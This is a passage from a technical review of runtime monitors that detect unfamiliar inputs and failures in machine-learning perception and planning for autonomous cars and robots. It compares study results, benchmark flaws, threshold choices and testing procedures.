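Yuhas and Easwaran found that risk fell from 0.634 to 0.210. The 42.3% reduction they report is the absolute difference between these values, and the reduction relative to the original risk is 67%.

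Adding a monitor changed the best settings for the object detector. The image width fell from 192 to 160 pixels, which left processor time for the OOD detector, and the object detector's confidence threshold fell from 0.20 to 0.14. Engineers who tuned the object detector before adding a monitor would have missed this design. Allowing more time per frame did not reduce the risk further, because the accuracy of the networks had become the limiting factor.

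The remaining risk is high. Most of it comes from needless braking, which has a severity of 1, so the system must be braking needlessly on more than 10% of the test frames. At four frames a second, that is an average of at least one needless braking command every 2.4 seconds. The count includes frames where the OOD detector correctly recognises heavy rain but the road is empty. Since 80% of the images in the dataset had more rain than the training images, a car in a drier place would brake less often.

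Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that their calculation unrealistically treats successive frames as independent, and that it holds only if the car meets the same mix of unusual cases as in the dataset. They also chose the internal variable of their OOD detector that responded best to rain. The study shows how to balance the two kinds of failure, but it is weak evidence about fog, glare or an unfamiliar obstacle.

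### Thresholds for shifts nobody has seen

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much knowing the shift in advance helps when setting a monitor's threshold. They used 24 monitors designed to reject image classifiers' wrong classifications. The nine test conditions included new classes of object, changes such as blur, and deliberate attacks on the classifier. For each condition, they tried four sets of tuning data: ordinary images alone, ordinary images with examples of the test condition, ordinary images with examples of the other eight conditions, and all of these together. They kept separate images for the final evaluation.

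Thresholds worked best when they were tuned only on examples of the test condition. Benchmark results obtained this way are therefore better than engineers should expect when a vehicle meets something new. Tuning on examples of the other eight conditions did not solve the problem. When the researchers assumed no knowledge of the coming shift, they got the best results by setting the threshold from the classifier's natural mistakes on ordinary images alone.

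The threshold also depends on which measure engineers optimise. Dang and colleagues first used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 trials, this produced a threshold that rejected every test image. Such a threshold can score well on F1 when errors are common in the tuning data. If 80% of the images are errors, for example, rejecting everything gives a score of 0.89 out of 1.

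They then tried

g-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

which is zero when the monitor rejects everything. It is a better measure for comparing monitors, but it gives equal weight to recall and false alarms and ignores how often hazards occur. The monitor that made the system 17 times worse in the cost example has a g-mean of 0.95.

Statistical calibration can limit either false alarms or misses more easily than both. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes one detector calibrated to keep false alarms below 5% and another to keep misses below 5%. The method cannot give a strong limit on both at once, and the second detector's miss rate exceeded 5% in the test. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates the alarm on whole trajectories, with the fallback controller in place. This avoids treating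 frames as independent, but the limit on misses weakens if new trajectories differ from those used for calibration.

### Unfamiliar inputs or model errors

Engineers must decide which inputs need an alarm before they can measure recall or false alarm rate. Guérin and colleagues argue that the monitor should raise an alarm when the model is wrong, partly because the boundary between familiar and OOD inputs is arbitrary. No particular level of brightness makes a photograph OOD, for example, so each research team picks its own cutoff. An input's OOD label also stays the same when engineers replace the network, although the new network makes different mistakes. Errors are easier to define, and researchers can count them on any labelled dataset.

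The choice affects which monitor appears best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on 54 combinations of network and test condition, and the monitors ranked differently at detecting OOD inputs than at detecting errors. One monitor draws boxes around the feature values of the training images, much like the model-error monitor in the runway experiment. It was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at catching OOD inputs. Leaving misclassified training images out of the reference data for a simple version of this monitor raised its average recall from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at 68%.

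*SAM3-O2D2* also shows how much the label matters. The method flagged 5% of familiar objects. Mistakes by the object detector, such as a wrong class or an empty box, accounted for 4.73 percentage points of this, and real objects that the method wrongly failed to confirm accounted for the other 0.27. Almost all of these "false alarms" would be correct if the purpose were to catch errors.

The main objection is that researchers can't count the errors a network will make in situations nobody has recorded, although a monitor may still detect that those situations are unfamiliar.

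The runway experiment supports this objection. Three of the four researchers who made the case for model errors later worked on that experiment. On noisy images, the model-error monitor missed most errors, while the input monitor rejected almost every image. The model-error monitor depends on values inside the network, which the noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the model-error monitor on the rest.

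*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered until people can no longer recognise them, although the classifier still gives the original label. Monitors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of these images, while one based on Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them at a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate. If only errors count, all those alarms are false because the classifier was right, yet few engineers would want a car to act on its answers for such images.

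Many existing detectors fit neither goal well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that methods based on features or logits test whether the network responds unusually, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes checking instead whether the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its output relies on. A monitor can do this in flight without knowing the correct answer.

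Model errors are a better standard than familiarity wherever engineers have labelled data, and errors that could cause harm are better still. Familiarity is still useful for conditions without labels, but using it means rejecting some good results. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare. Such images may be rare across a whole fleet over a year, but a single drone in fog could lose its camera-based functions for an entire flight.

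### Faults in benchmark tests

The most common way to create OOD inputs is to take images from a different dataset, which usually changes several things at once. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) separated two of these changes, object class and image style. The familiar data were realistic images of certain classes, and the test data were realistic images of other classes, sketches of the same classes, or sketches of other classes. Detection was easiest when both class and style changed, and hardest when only the class changed. A detector tested on a new dataset may therefore be responding to the style of the images, and could miss a new kind of obstacle filmed by the car's usual camera. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) warns that detectors can also respond to hidden differences in how researchers collected the images.

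Detectors can perform much worse on cleaner tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from a standard dataset that, on close inspection, belong to none of its classes. Because these images come from the same source as the familiar ones, detectors get less help from differences in style. No combination of classifier and detector had a false positive rate below 51% at a true positive rate of 95%. For leading supervised methods, this rate was 3.8 times as high as on another recent test set.

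Tests of object detectors have another flaw, because a monitor that scores boxes cannot score an object that has no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard benchmark for this task and found that a detector trained on driving images produced no boxes for 59% of the images in one OOD set. The AUROC and FPR95 results left these images out, so a monitor could score well while the detector overlooked most unfamiliar objects. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images also contained people, whom the detector had learned to recognise, and the benchmark counted a correct box around a person as an error.

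Montoya and colleagues removed such images and added measures of how many unfamiliar objects a detector finds and how many it mistakes for familiar ones. Unfamiliar objects that resembled familiar ones were found more often than very different objects, but were also more often mistaken for familiar ones. Overlooking an object in a car's path may be more dangerous than misidentifying it.

### A test procedure

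Engineers need separate data for fitting the monitor, choosing its threshold and evaluating it. They should divide the data by drive, flight or location, as in the runway experiment. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the evaluation results, they need new evaluation data. They should also leave at least one kind of shift out of the design process, so that the evaluation includes a shift the monitor wasn't designed for.

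The evaluation also needs enough hours of ordinary operation to measure the false alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours with no false alarms, or about 470 hours with one. These figures assume that false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate.

Each shift should come in several degrees of severity. The runway experiment shows why. These are its results for artificial fog, converted from shares of all images:

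| Fog | Network's error rate | Errors caught by input monitor | Correct results it discarded | Errors caught by model-error monitor | Correct results it discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

Testing only in heavy fog would make the input monitor look better than it is, because it catches nearly every error there. The full table shows that it discards correct results at almost the same rate as wrong ones. It detects fog but does not distinguish images the network can handle from those it can't, and the network gets only slightly worse as the fog thickens. The model-error monitor is more selective but misses most errors at every fog level.

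The next step is to test the whole machine with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulation tests that play the same scenarios both ways to find which accidents the monitor prevented and which interventions were unnecessary. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for such a comparison:

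- *Safety gain* is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- *Residual hazard* is the safety the system would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the mission performance without the monitor minus the performance with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that perception errors cause in the unmonitored system. Safety gain can be negative, for example when a drone's monitor rejects a good landing site and leaves only worse ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures to evaluate a perception monitor for automated driving.

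Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. They ran the scenario 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detections appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They then evaluated the same monitor by frame and by accident:

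| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, over whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors, counted by frame, and rejected few good frames. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half the accidents. It also reduced availability by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The accident figure is very uncertain, since only about eight runs had an accident without the monitor. The simulated car could also stop instantly, which probably made the monitor look more effective than it would be on a road.

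It is difficult to compare drives with and without the monitor fairly, because an early false alarm may slow the car so that it never meets the hazard that caused the crash in the unmonitored run. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, avoided this by recording each simulated drive without the monitor and then replaying the same actions with it switched on. They logged every alarm but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This method tests whether the monitor can prevent a particular accident, but it leaves out any accidents that false alarms would cause. Engineers therefore also need runs in which the monitor can intervene at any time.

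Developers must repeat these tests whenever they retrain the driving software. Terrosi and colleagues found that improving the software could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the vehicle less safe. Suppose the original software gets into 100 hazardous situations over some distance and the monitor resolves 90 of them, leaving 10 accidents. A retrained version gets into only 40 over the same distance, but these are mostly kinds that the monitor handles badly. If the monitor resolves 24, 16 accidents remain.

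## What tests on driving systems have found

Most tests of monitors for driving software use simulators or recorded drives. In these tests, monitors often warn of a simulated crash several seconds before it happens. Few experiments use the warnings to change how the car drives. In one that did, the car completed far fewer trips because it slowed down when its planner was uncertain.

### Predicting simulated crashes from camera images

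In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that scores camera images by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They trained three steering networks and the autoencoder on sunny laps of three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator. They then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, and recorded 72 drives at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). They counted a drive as failing when the car crashed or left the road.

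SelfOracle averages the errors of successive frames, so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. To set the threshold, it fits a smooth curve to the errors from sunny driving and cuts off the highest 5% or 1%. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in the window that ended just over four seconds before a failure. These are the results for the autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting:

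| Intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sun | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1%, but no setting in the results achieved both. At the looser setting, the false alarm rate was 4.6% per window, or about 55 false alarms in an hour of sunny driving. In altered conditions, only 28% of the alarms came before a failure. SelfOracle still did much better than the baseline, DeepRoad, which compares image features with those of the nearest training images. DeepRoad predicted 33% of the failures at the looser setting, with about as many false alarms.

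Four seconds would be enough time to stop at this speed, but the researchers scored SelfOracle on recordings and never let it brake. The long warning may also be misleading, because SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather, in which failures were common, more than the approach of a particular failure. Its performance fell only slightly when alarms were required six seconds before a failure, and Stocco and colleagues suggest this is because the altered conditions were present for much of each drive.

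A later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), supports this explanation. It tested SelfOracle and other monitors on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures happened in bad weather, and others in sunshine with steering networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. On the faulty networks, SelfOracle's recall was 82% one second before the failure but 41% three seconds before, probably because a sunny road looks ordinary until the car starts to leave it.

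The comparison also covered ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering network, along with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. The ensembles did best. These are averages over all the failures:

| Monitor | Recall 1 s before | Recall 3 s before | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 37% |
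| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 96% |

The last column averages the results at one, two and three seconds. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle, so computing time was not an obstacle here. The steering network is small, though, and an ensemble of large driving models would need much more computation.

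Results would probably be worse on a road. The researchers picked each monitor's threshold by its score on these same failures. The ensembles also appear to have scored recordings of cars that other networks were steering. If so, their disagreement on the faulty networks' drives reflected the unusual view from a car leaving its lane rather than anything inside the failing network. Two of the three researchers had also worked on SelfOracle, so the comparison is not an independent replication.

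### Ensembles on unfamiliar roads

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble both to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose a safer path through them. Each network in the ensemble learned from an expert's driving, and estimates how likely the expert would be to take a given path *y* in a scene *x*. The monitor's score is the variance of these estimates across the networks:

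u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y|x)]

where q_k is the likelihood given by network *k*. The planner can then choose the path whose worst estimate is best. Suppose three networks give one path log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −6, and give another −3 each time. The first path has the better average, but the cautious planner takes the second because no network considers it very unlikely. The second path's variance is zero, and the first path's is about 5.6.

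The researchers trained the networks in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on kinds of road that the town did not have. They compared two versions of their planner with a planner that used a single network:

| Road | Trials | Single network | Ensemble, average estimate | Ensemble, worst estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
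| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The figures are shares of trips completed without a collision or traffic violation. The ensemble helped on every kind of road, but most trips through roundabouts still failed. Violations per kilometre did not fall consistently, and those measurements were too noisy to rank the planners.

To test detection, the team examined the score four seconds before impact in 50 crashes for each method. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. The main results do not include a false alarm rate. In another experiment, the car requested a demonstration from CARLA's autopilot whenever the variance passed a threshold, and learned from it during the drive. Success rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that a network updated this way can forget what it learned earlier.

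The ensemble score did not transfer well to recorded traffic. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) lists results for two five-network versions of this approach on Shifts, a dataset of real drives whose test scenes include new cities and weather. Their AUROCs were 52% and 51%, close to chance. This does not contradict the CARLA result, because the CARLA test measured whether the score was high before a crash, while the Shifts test measured whether it separated new places and weather from familiar ones, regardless of whether the networks could handle them.

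### Forecasting the past

A car's trajectory predictor forecasts where nearby road users will go. Its error would be a natural signal of trouble, but the car cannot measure that error until the future arrives. The April 2026 method of De Vita and colleagues avoids the wait by forecasting movement that the car has already observed:

1. Split the observed path in half. On Shifts, which supplies five seconds of history, each half lasts about 2.5 seconds.
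2. Pass the first half through the predictor's existing encoder, the part that turns a path and its surroundings into internal features. The encoder stays unchanged, so the car's real forecasts do too.
3. Use a separately trained decoder to forecast the second half from those features. The forecast is a probability distribution over paths.
4. Compute the loss *L*, which is high when the path that the road user actually took was improbable under the forecast.
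5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*, the input to the decoder's last layer.

The score is the length of that gradient:

S = ‖∇_h L‖

The gradient measures how sharply the loss would change if the decoder's internal features changed slightly, which is different from the size of the loss. For a simple bell-shaped forecast with an error *r* and standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to the forecast position has size r/σ². An error of one metre therefore counts four times as much when the decoder predicted a standard deviation of half a metre as when it predicted one metre. On Shifts, the gradient reached an AUROC of 71%, compared with 51% for the loss from the same decoder and 57% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

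The team also created artificial shifts in Argoverse, another dataset of recorded traffic, by removing right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, higher than the baselines each time, but results varied between runs, and the removed manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones. The researchers suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. When the removed manoeuvres produce smaller gradients, an alarm for large gradients would respond more to familiar manoeuvres, and engineers would need examples of the shift to know to reverse it.

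The strongest results come from Highway, a simple traffic simulator. De Vita and colleagues trained a driving policy by trial and error, then ran the monitor on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. They took the score one second before impact. The monitor's AUROC was 96% at both intersections and roundabouts, while an autoencoder's was 64% at intersections and 85% at roundabouts. Every method did almost perfectly on merging traffic, so this task does little to distinguish them. Scoring took 3 to 4 milliseconds.

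With one second of warning, a car travelling at 50 km/h would still hit a stationary obstacle at about 35 km/h, given the braking and half-second delay assumed earlier. The monitor ran live but never intervened, and the team reports no false alarm rate. Half the episodes were collisions, a far higher share than in real traffic.

### How prediction errors change over time

Guo and Su's March 2026 monitor, described earlier, tracks changes in the real prediction errors once they are known. It applies MMD and CUSUM to pairs of successive errors, because errors switch between a low and a high level even in ordinary traffic. In their data, the probability of a switch at each step was 0.15 for cars following one another on a motorway and 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians.

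They tested the monitor on three sets of recorded traffic. To create a shift, they moved the recorded positions of vehicles by up to one metre, and by half a metre on average, while keeping speeds and accelerations plausible. This raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. The best baseline was their own 2025 method:

| Traffic | AUROC, 2026 method | AUROC, 2025 method | False alarms at 95% recall, 2026 method | False alarms at 95% recall, 2025 method |
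|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 93% | 88% | 24% | 36% |
| Mixed urban | 89% | 82% | 31% | 43% |
| Dense urban | 84% | 77% | 39% | 51% |

The new method does better in every test, but a monitor that catches 95% of shifts still gives false alarms on 25% to 40% of ordinary data. The displacements are intended to represent the effects of snow, sensor faults and vehicles cutting in, but the tests did not use recordings of those events.

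The method's guarantee limits the worst-case average delay, measured in prediction errors, to

m·h / (√d − √a)² + m·√d / (√d − √a)

where *m* is the number of errors in a block and *h* is the alarm threshold. The size of the shift enters through *d*, the MMD between shifted and familiar errors minus CUSUM's allowance. The term *a* accounts for sampling noise and for dependence between errors. The formula is useful only if *d* is larger than *a*, and *a* cannot be smaller than √(2/(m − 1)). With the blocks of 50 that Guo and Su used, that minimum is 0.20. Their allowance was 0.05, so the guarantee covers only shifts with an MMD above 0.25, five times the average for ordinary blocks. The monitor may still detect smaller shifts, but without a guaranteed delay.

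A second guarantee is that the average time to a false alarm is at least m·exp(q·h). The paper gives no numerical value for the constant *q*, so an engineer cannot use this formula alone to choose a threshold for, say, one false alarm per 100 hours.

At matched false alarm levels, the new method cut the detection delay by 15% to 35%. The absolute delays are harder to interpret. In one test the reported delay is 17.5 steps, which is hard to reconcile with an alarm rule that waits for blocks of 50 errors, and the average time to a false alarm is about 2, with no unit given. On a car, the delay would include the wait for the errors, because the full error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later. At ten forecasts a second, a block takes five seconds to fill. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whether to slow down or leave a road than to emergency braking.

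### Monitors for end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a planned path. Its internal features seem promising for detecting problems, and monitors that used internal features performed best in the runway experiment described earlier. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether such features add any information to what can be observed from outside the model.

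One study tested monitors on VAD, which plans the next three seconds of driving from camera images, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. A plan counted as a failure if it was more than two metres from the human driver's path on average, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. By this definition, VAD failed on 31% of 5,119 frames. Some monitors measured only how unusual VAD's features were compared with those from training. Others were small networks trained on labelled failures.

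| Monitor | Information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | Camera features | 50% |
| Novelty score | Features in VAD's overhead view of the scene | 53% |
| Trained on failures | VAD's internal planning features | 84% |
| Trained on failures | Car's motion, route command and planned path | 90% |
| Trained on failures | All of the last two rows | 89% |

The novelty scores were nearly useless. The best monitor had no access to VAD's internals, and adding internal features did not improve it. Rejecting the riskiest 20% of frames reduced the failure rate from 31% across all frames to 17% among those that remained.

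A plan can differ from the human's path and still be safe, so the researchers also tried physical definitions of failure. When failure meant passing within a metre of another road user, the internal features and the outside information both scored about 70%. When it meant touching the edge of the road, the outside information again scored higher, with 82% against 78%.

Some of the high scores come from recognising difficult manoeuvres. VAD's heading was often wrong in turns but seldom on straight roads, so a monitor that used only the route command, such as "turn left", reached an AUROC of 80% on heading errors. Within sharp turns, where a warning would be most useful, every monitor performed near chance.

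Novelty scores did better on a perception task. LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around a car from seven cameras, tended to be less accurate when its internal features were unusual, and a novelty score detected its errors with an AUROC of 73%. Monitors trained on labelled errors reached 78% using the internal features and 83% using only the predicted lanes. The error measure left out lanes that the network missed entirely, which a driver might consider a more serious mistake.

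The researchers did not introduce a shift into either dataset, so these results do not show how well novelty scores detect fog or a new city. They do show that how unusual a scene is can be almost unrelated to how bad the plan is. A monitor trained on past failures has the opposite weakness, because it may miss kinds of failure that were not in its training data.

### When the monitor controls the car

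*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a direct comparison of monitors that can change what the car does. The researchers used Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes that come in pairs, one with familiar conditions and one with an unfamiliar variation. The driving model was SparseDriveV2, which uses cameras. The researchers left it unchanged and built different safety systems around it, including their own versions of several published methods. The table gives the share of routes that the car completed successfully, out of 80 of each kind:

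| Safety system | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 53% |
| Slow down when the planner is uncertain | 60% | 33% |
| Brake when too close to another road user | 66% | 45% |
| Language model chooses whether to continue or stop | 53% | 45% |
| *AutoAgent0* | 83% | 85% |

The uncertainty monitor measured how evenly the driving model scored its candidate paths. The car completed 26 unfamiliar routes with the monitor and 42 without it. A car that stops and never restarts also fails its route, so the drop does not necessarily reflect more accidents. On familiar routes, the car's driving score rose from 70 to 75 with the monitor, although it finished fewer of them. The score combines progress with penalties for violations, so the monitor probably prevented some collisions but left the car stuck. The comparison does not include collision counts for the individual monitors,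 and each system drove each route only once.

The system that did best, also called AutoAgent0, first compares camera and lidar data to find missed or false objects. Fixed rules then reject any planned path that would hit something, leave the road or fail to make progress. If they reject every path, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle, and the rules check that as well. Adding these parts one at a time shows what each contributed:

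| Parts in use | Collisions per route | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63% |
| With rules | 0.095 | 60% |
| With rules and corrected scene | 0.050 | 74% |
| With rules, corrected scene and recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83% |

The rules cut collisions by 79% and reduced completed routes by only three percentage points. Interventions can therefore prevent collisions while still letting the car make progress. The rules check for specific dangers on the planned path, whereas uncertainty may be high even when the road ahead is clear. Correcting the scene improved both measures, partly by removing false objects that had caused needless interventions. The recovery manoeuvres then freed cars that would have stayed put, but caused more collisions than braking alone.

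Some of this gain comes from better perception rather than monitoring, since AutoAgent0 adds lidar and specially trained detectors for pedestrians and obstacles. Given perfect information about the scene, it completed 90% of routes. It attempts about 20 recoveries per kilometre, and each decision by the vision-language model takes seconds. In a second, photorealistic simulator, it raised the same driving model's success rate from 49% to 64%, but the comfort score fell from 93 to 76.

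### What the studies measured

The seven studies differ so much in what they count as a success that their headline figures are not comparable:

| Study | What the monitor had to detect or prevent | Warning time | False alarms | Did it affect the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues | Simulated collisions and road departures | Over 4 s | 4.6% of sunny windows at 77% recall | No |
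| Filos and colleagues | Simulated crashes and failed trips | 4 s | No rate in main results | Yes |
| Grewal and colleagues | Simulated road departures | 1 to 3 s | Share of correct alarms only | No |
| De Vita and colleagues | New cities and weather, missing manoeuvres, simulated collisions | 1 s for collisions | No rate | No |
| Guo and Su | Displaced vehicle paths | None, alarm follows the shift | 24% to 39% at 95% recall | No |
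| Advani and colleagues | Inaccurate lane maps and bad plans | Up to 3 s for plans | No rate per hour | No |
| *AutoAgent0* | Collisions and failed routes | Not measured | 20 recovery attempts per km, right or wrong | Yes |

The weakest evidence of safety is that a monitor can tell one group of inputs from another, which is what the Shifts result and SafeML's test with a missing class of traffic sign show. Predicting errors is more useful, but many errors are harmless, and some of VAD's plans that departed from a human's path would have been safe. Collisions and completed trips are closest to what a passenger or pedestrian cares about. Tests need to report both, because a car that never moves could have no collisions but would complete no trips.

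Only two of the seven studies let the monitor's output change the driving, and both did so in simulators. The emergency braking study described earlier also relied on simulated images. Four of the seven used recordings from real vehicles for at least some tests, but a recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked. None of the seven ran a monitor on a moving car, so none measured how often a monitor would interrupt an ordinary journey on a real road.

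## What tests on robots have found

A robot arm can drop the same object hundreds of times in a laboratory without hurting anyone, so researchers can test its monitor on real failures more easily than with a car. The failure may be a collision, a fall or a spoiled task, such as a badly folded towel. In several tests, monitors detected most failures, but often only as they happened. Few studies measured whether an alarm helped the robot recover.

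### Fast in familiar places, cautious in new ones

When a robot explores a place without a map, conventional planners use only what it has already observed, which keeps it safe but slow. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) gave a robot a neural network that predicts collisions from camera images, so the robot could drive faster where the way ahead looked clear. When an autoencoder marked an image as novel, the robot stopped using the network and went back to cautious driving.

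In familiar types of surroundings, the robot travelled 50% faster than with the cautious planner alone. In new surroundings it lost this speed advantage but collected images for further training, which made more places familiar over time. Richter reports collision-free driving at up to twice the speed of conventional planners in a doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*. That result comes from an earlier collision model that did not use raw camera images, so it does not show how safely the camera-based robot drove.

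A false alarm only slows this robot down. Failing to flag an unfamiliar image is more serious, because the robot then drives fast on a prediction that may be wrong. Autoencoders can miss unfamiliar images, as they did in the simulated drives in fog.

Later robots used similar signals to stop or change direction. *GONet* (2018) describes a network that uses camera images to predict whether a robot can cross the ground ahead. In demonstrations, it stopped the robot before it could hit obstacles or fall down stairs. *SCALE* (2024) describes a robot that estimates how unfamiliar its surroundings would become along each possible path, then takes the path that leads back to familiar places. In three outdoor environments, this let the robot correct its course and reach its goal without human help.

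### Inconsistent plans

Many robot arms learn by imitating human demonstrations. Their control software, called a policy, is often generative, meaning that it samples an action from a range of plausible ones. The policy plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. If it plans 16 actions and executes eight, for example, the last eight of one plan cover the same period as the first eight of the next.

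Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this overlap to detect erratic behaviour. A policy that is working normally should keep to its plan, whereas a failing one may switch repeatedly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Two sampled plans can also differ by chance, so their method, called STAC, samples a whole batch of plans each time and compares the two batches. Its score is the running total

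η = Σ D(previous plans, new plans)

where D is a statistical distance, such as MMD, over the period that both batches cover. The monitor raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold set from successful attempts.

A robot can also fail while following a consistent plan, such as by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, the researchers gave a vision-language model a video of the attempt, a description of the task and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which the researchers considered acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs an immediate response. Their monitor, Sentinel, runs both checks in parallel.

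One simulated test involved two mobile robots closing a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of altered size and shape. The table compares Sentinel and its two parts with a monitor that measured how far image features lay from those of successful attempts:

| Monitor | Failures detected, all boxes | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, altered boxes | Average time to alarm, altered boxes |
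|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between image features | 100% | 5% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 77% | 11% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel | 100% | 14% | 10% | 14.3 s |

The feature monitor raised an alarm on every attempt with an altered box, including the successful ones. It was fast because it reacted to the box rather than to any mistake by the robots. When GPT-4o was given a single image instead of a video, it reported every attempt as a failure.

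STAC did much worse when the researchers chose changes that mainly made the robots stall or drift. It detected 44% of those failures, or 93% with the vision-language model added. Vision-language models have improved since 2024, but their delay is still a reason not to use them for urgent decisions. *RAFAIL* (2026) avoids the delay by using such a model only before the task, to label progress and important relationships between objects in successful demonstrations. A smaller monitor learns from these labels and runs alone during the task.

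In another test, on a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successful attempts. Its average detection time was 9.6 seconds. STAC alone caught eight of the failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Ten failures are too few to show that Sentinel rarely misses one, since a monitor that catches 74% of failures in the long run would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

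Sentinel learns without examples of failure. STAC's threshold bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful attempt, if the attempt comes from the same conditions as the calibration attempts. This guarantee does not cover the combined monitor, because the vision-language model can add false alarms. It also does not cover missed failures, which Agia and colleagues explain would require failed attempts for calibration. The real robot had only ten calibration attempts, too few for a conformal threshold to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% guarantee would need at least 19.

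### Learning from successes alone

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) watched one robot policy try to place a square on a peg. Sometimes the square slipped out of the gripper early, sometimes late, and sometimes it landed at an angle. A monitor trained on some of these failures might miss the others, so the paper's method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful attempts and treats any strong departure from them as a possible failure.

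The researchers compared several scores, most of which do not require the policy to produce extra plans. The most consistent, logpZO, uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful attempts into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. If Z is the result for a new observation, the score is

s = ‖Z‖²

Familiar observations should give values of Z near the centre of the distribution, and unfamiliar ones should give values further out.

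FAIL-Detect compares the score with a conformal threshold that changes during the task. Suppose the score is normally about 1 while an arm reaches for an object and about 4 while it grasps the object. A fixed threshold would have to be above 4, so it would not flag a score of 3 during the reach, three times the normal value, but a changing threshold can. However, the threshold depends on the time since the start rather than the stage of the task, so a slow but successful attempt may be compared with the threshold for a later stage.

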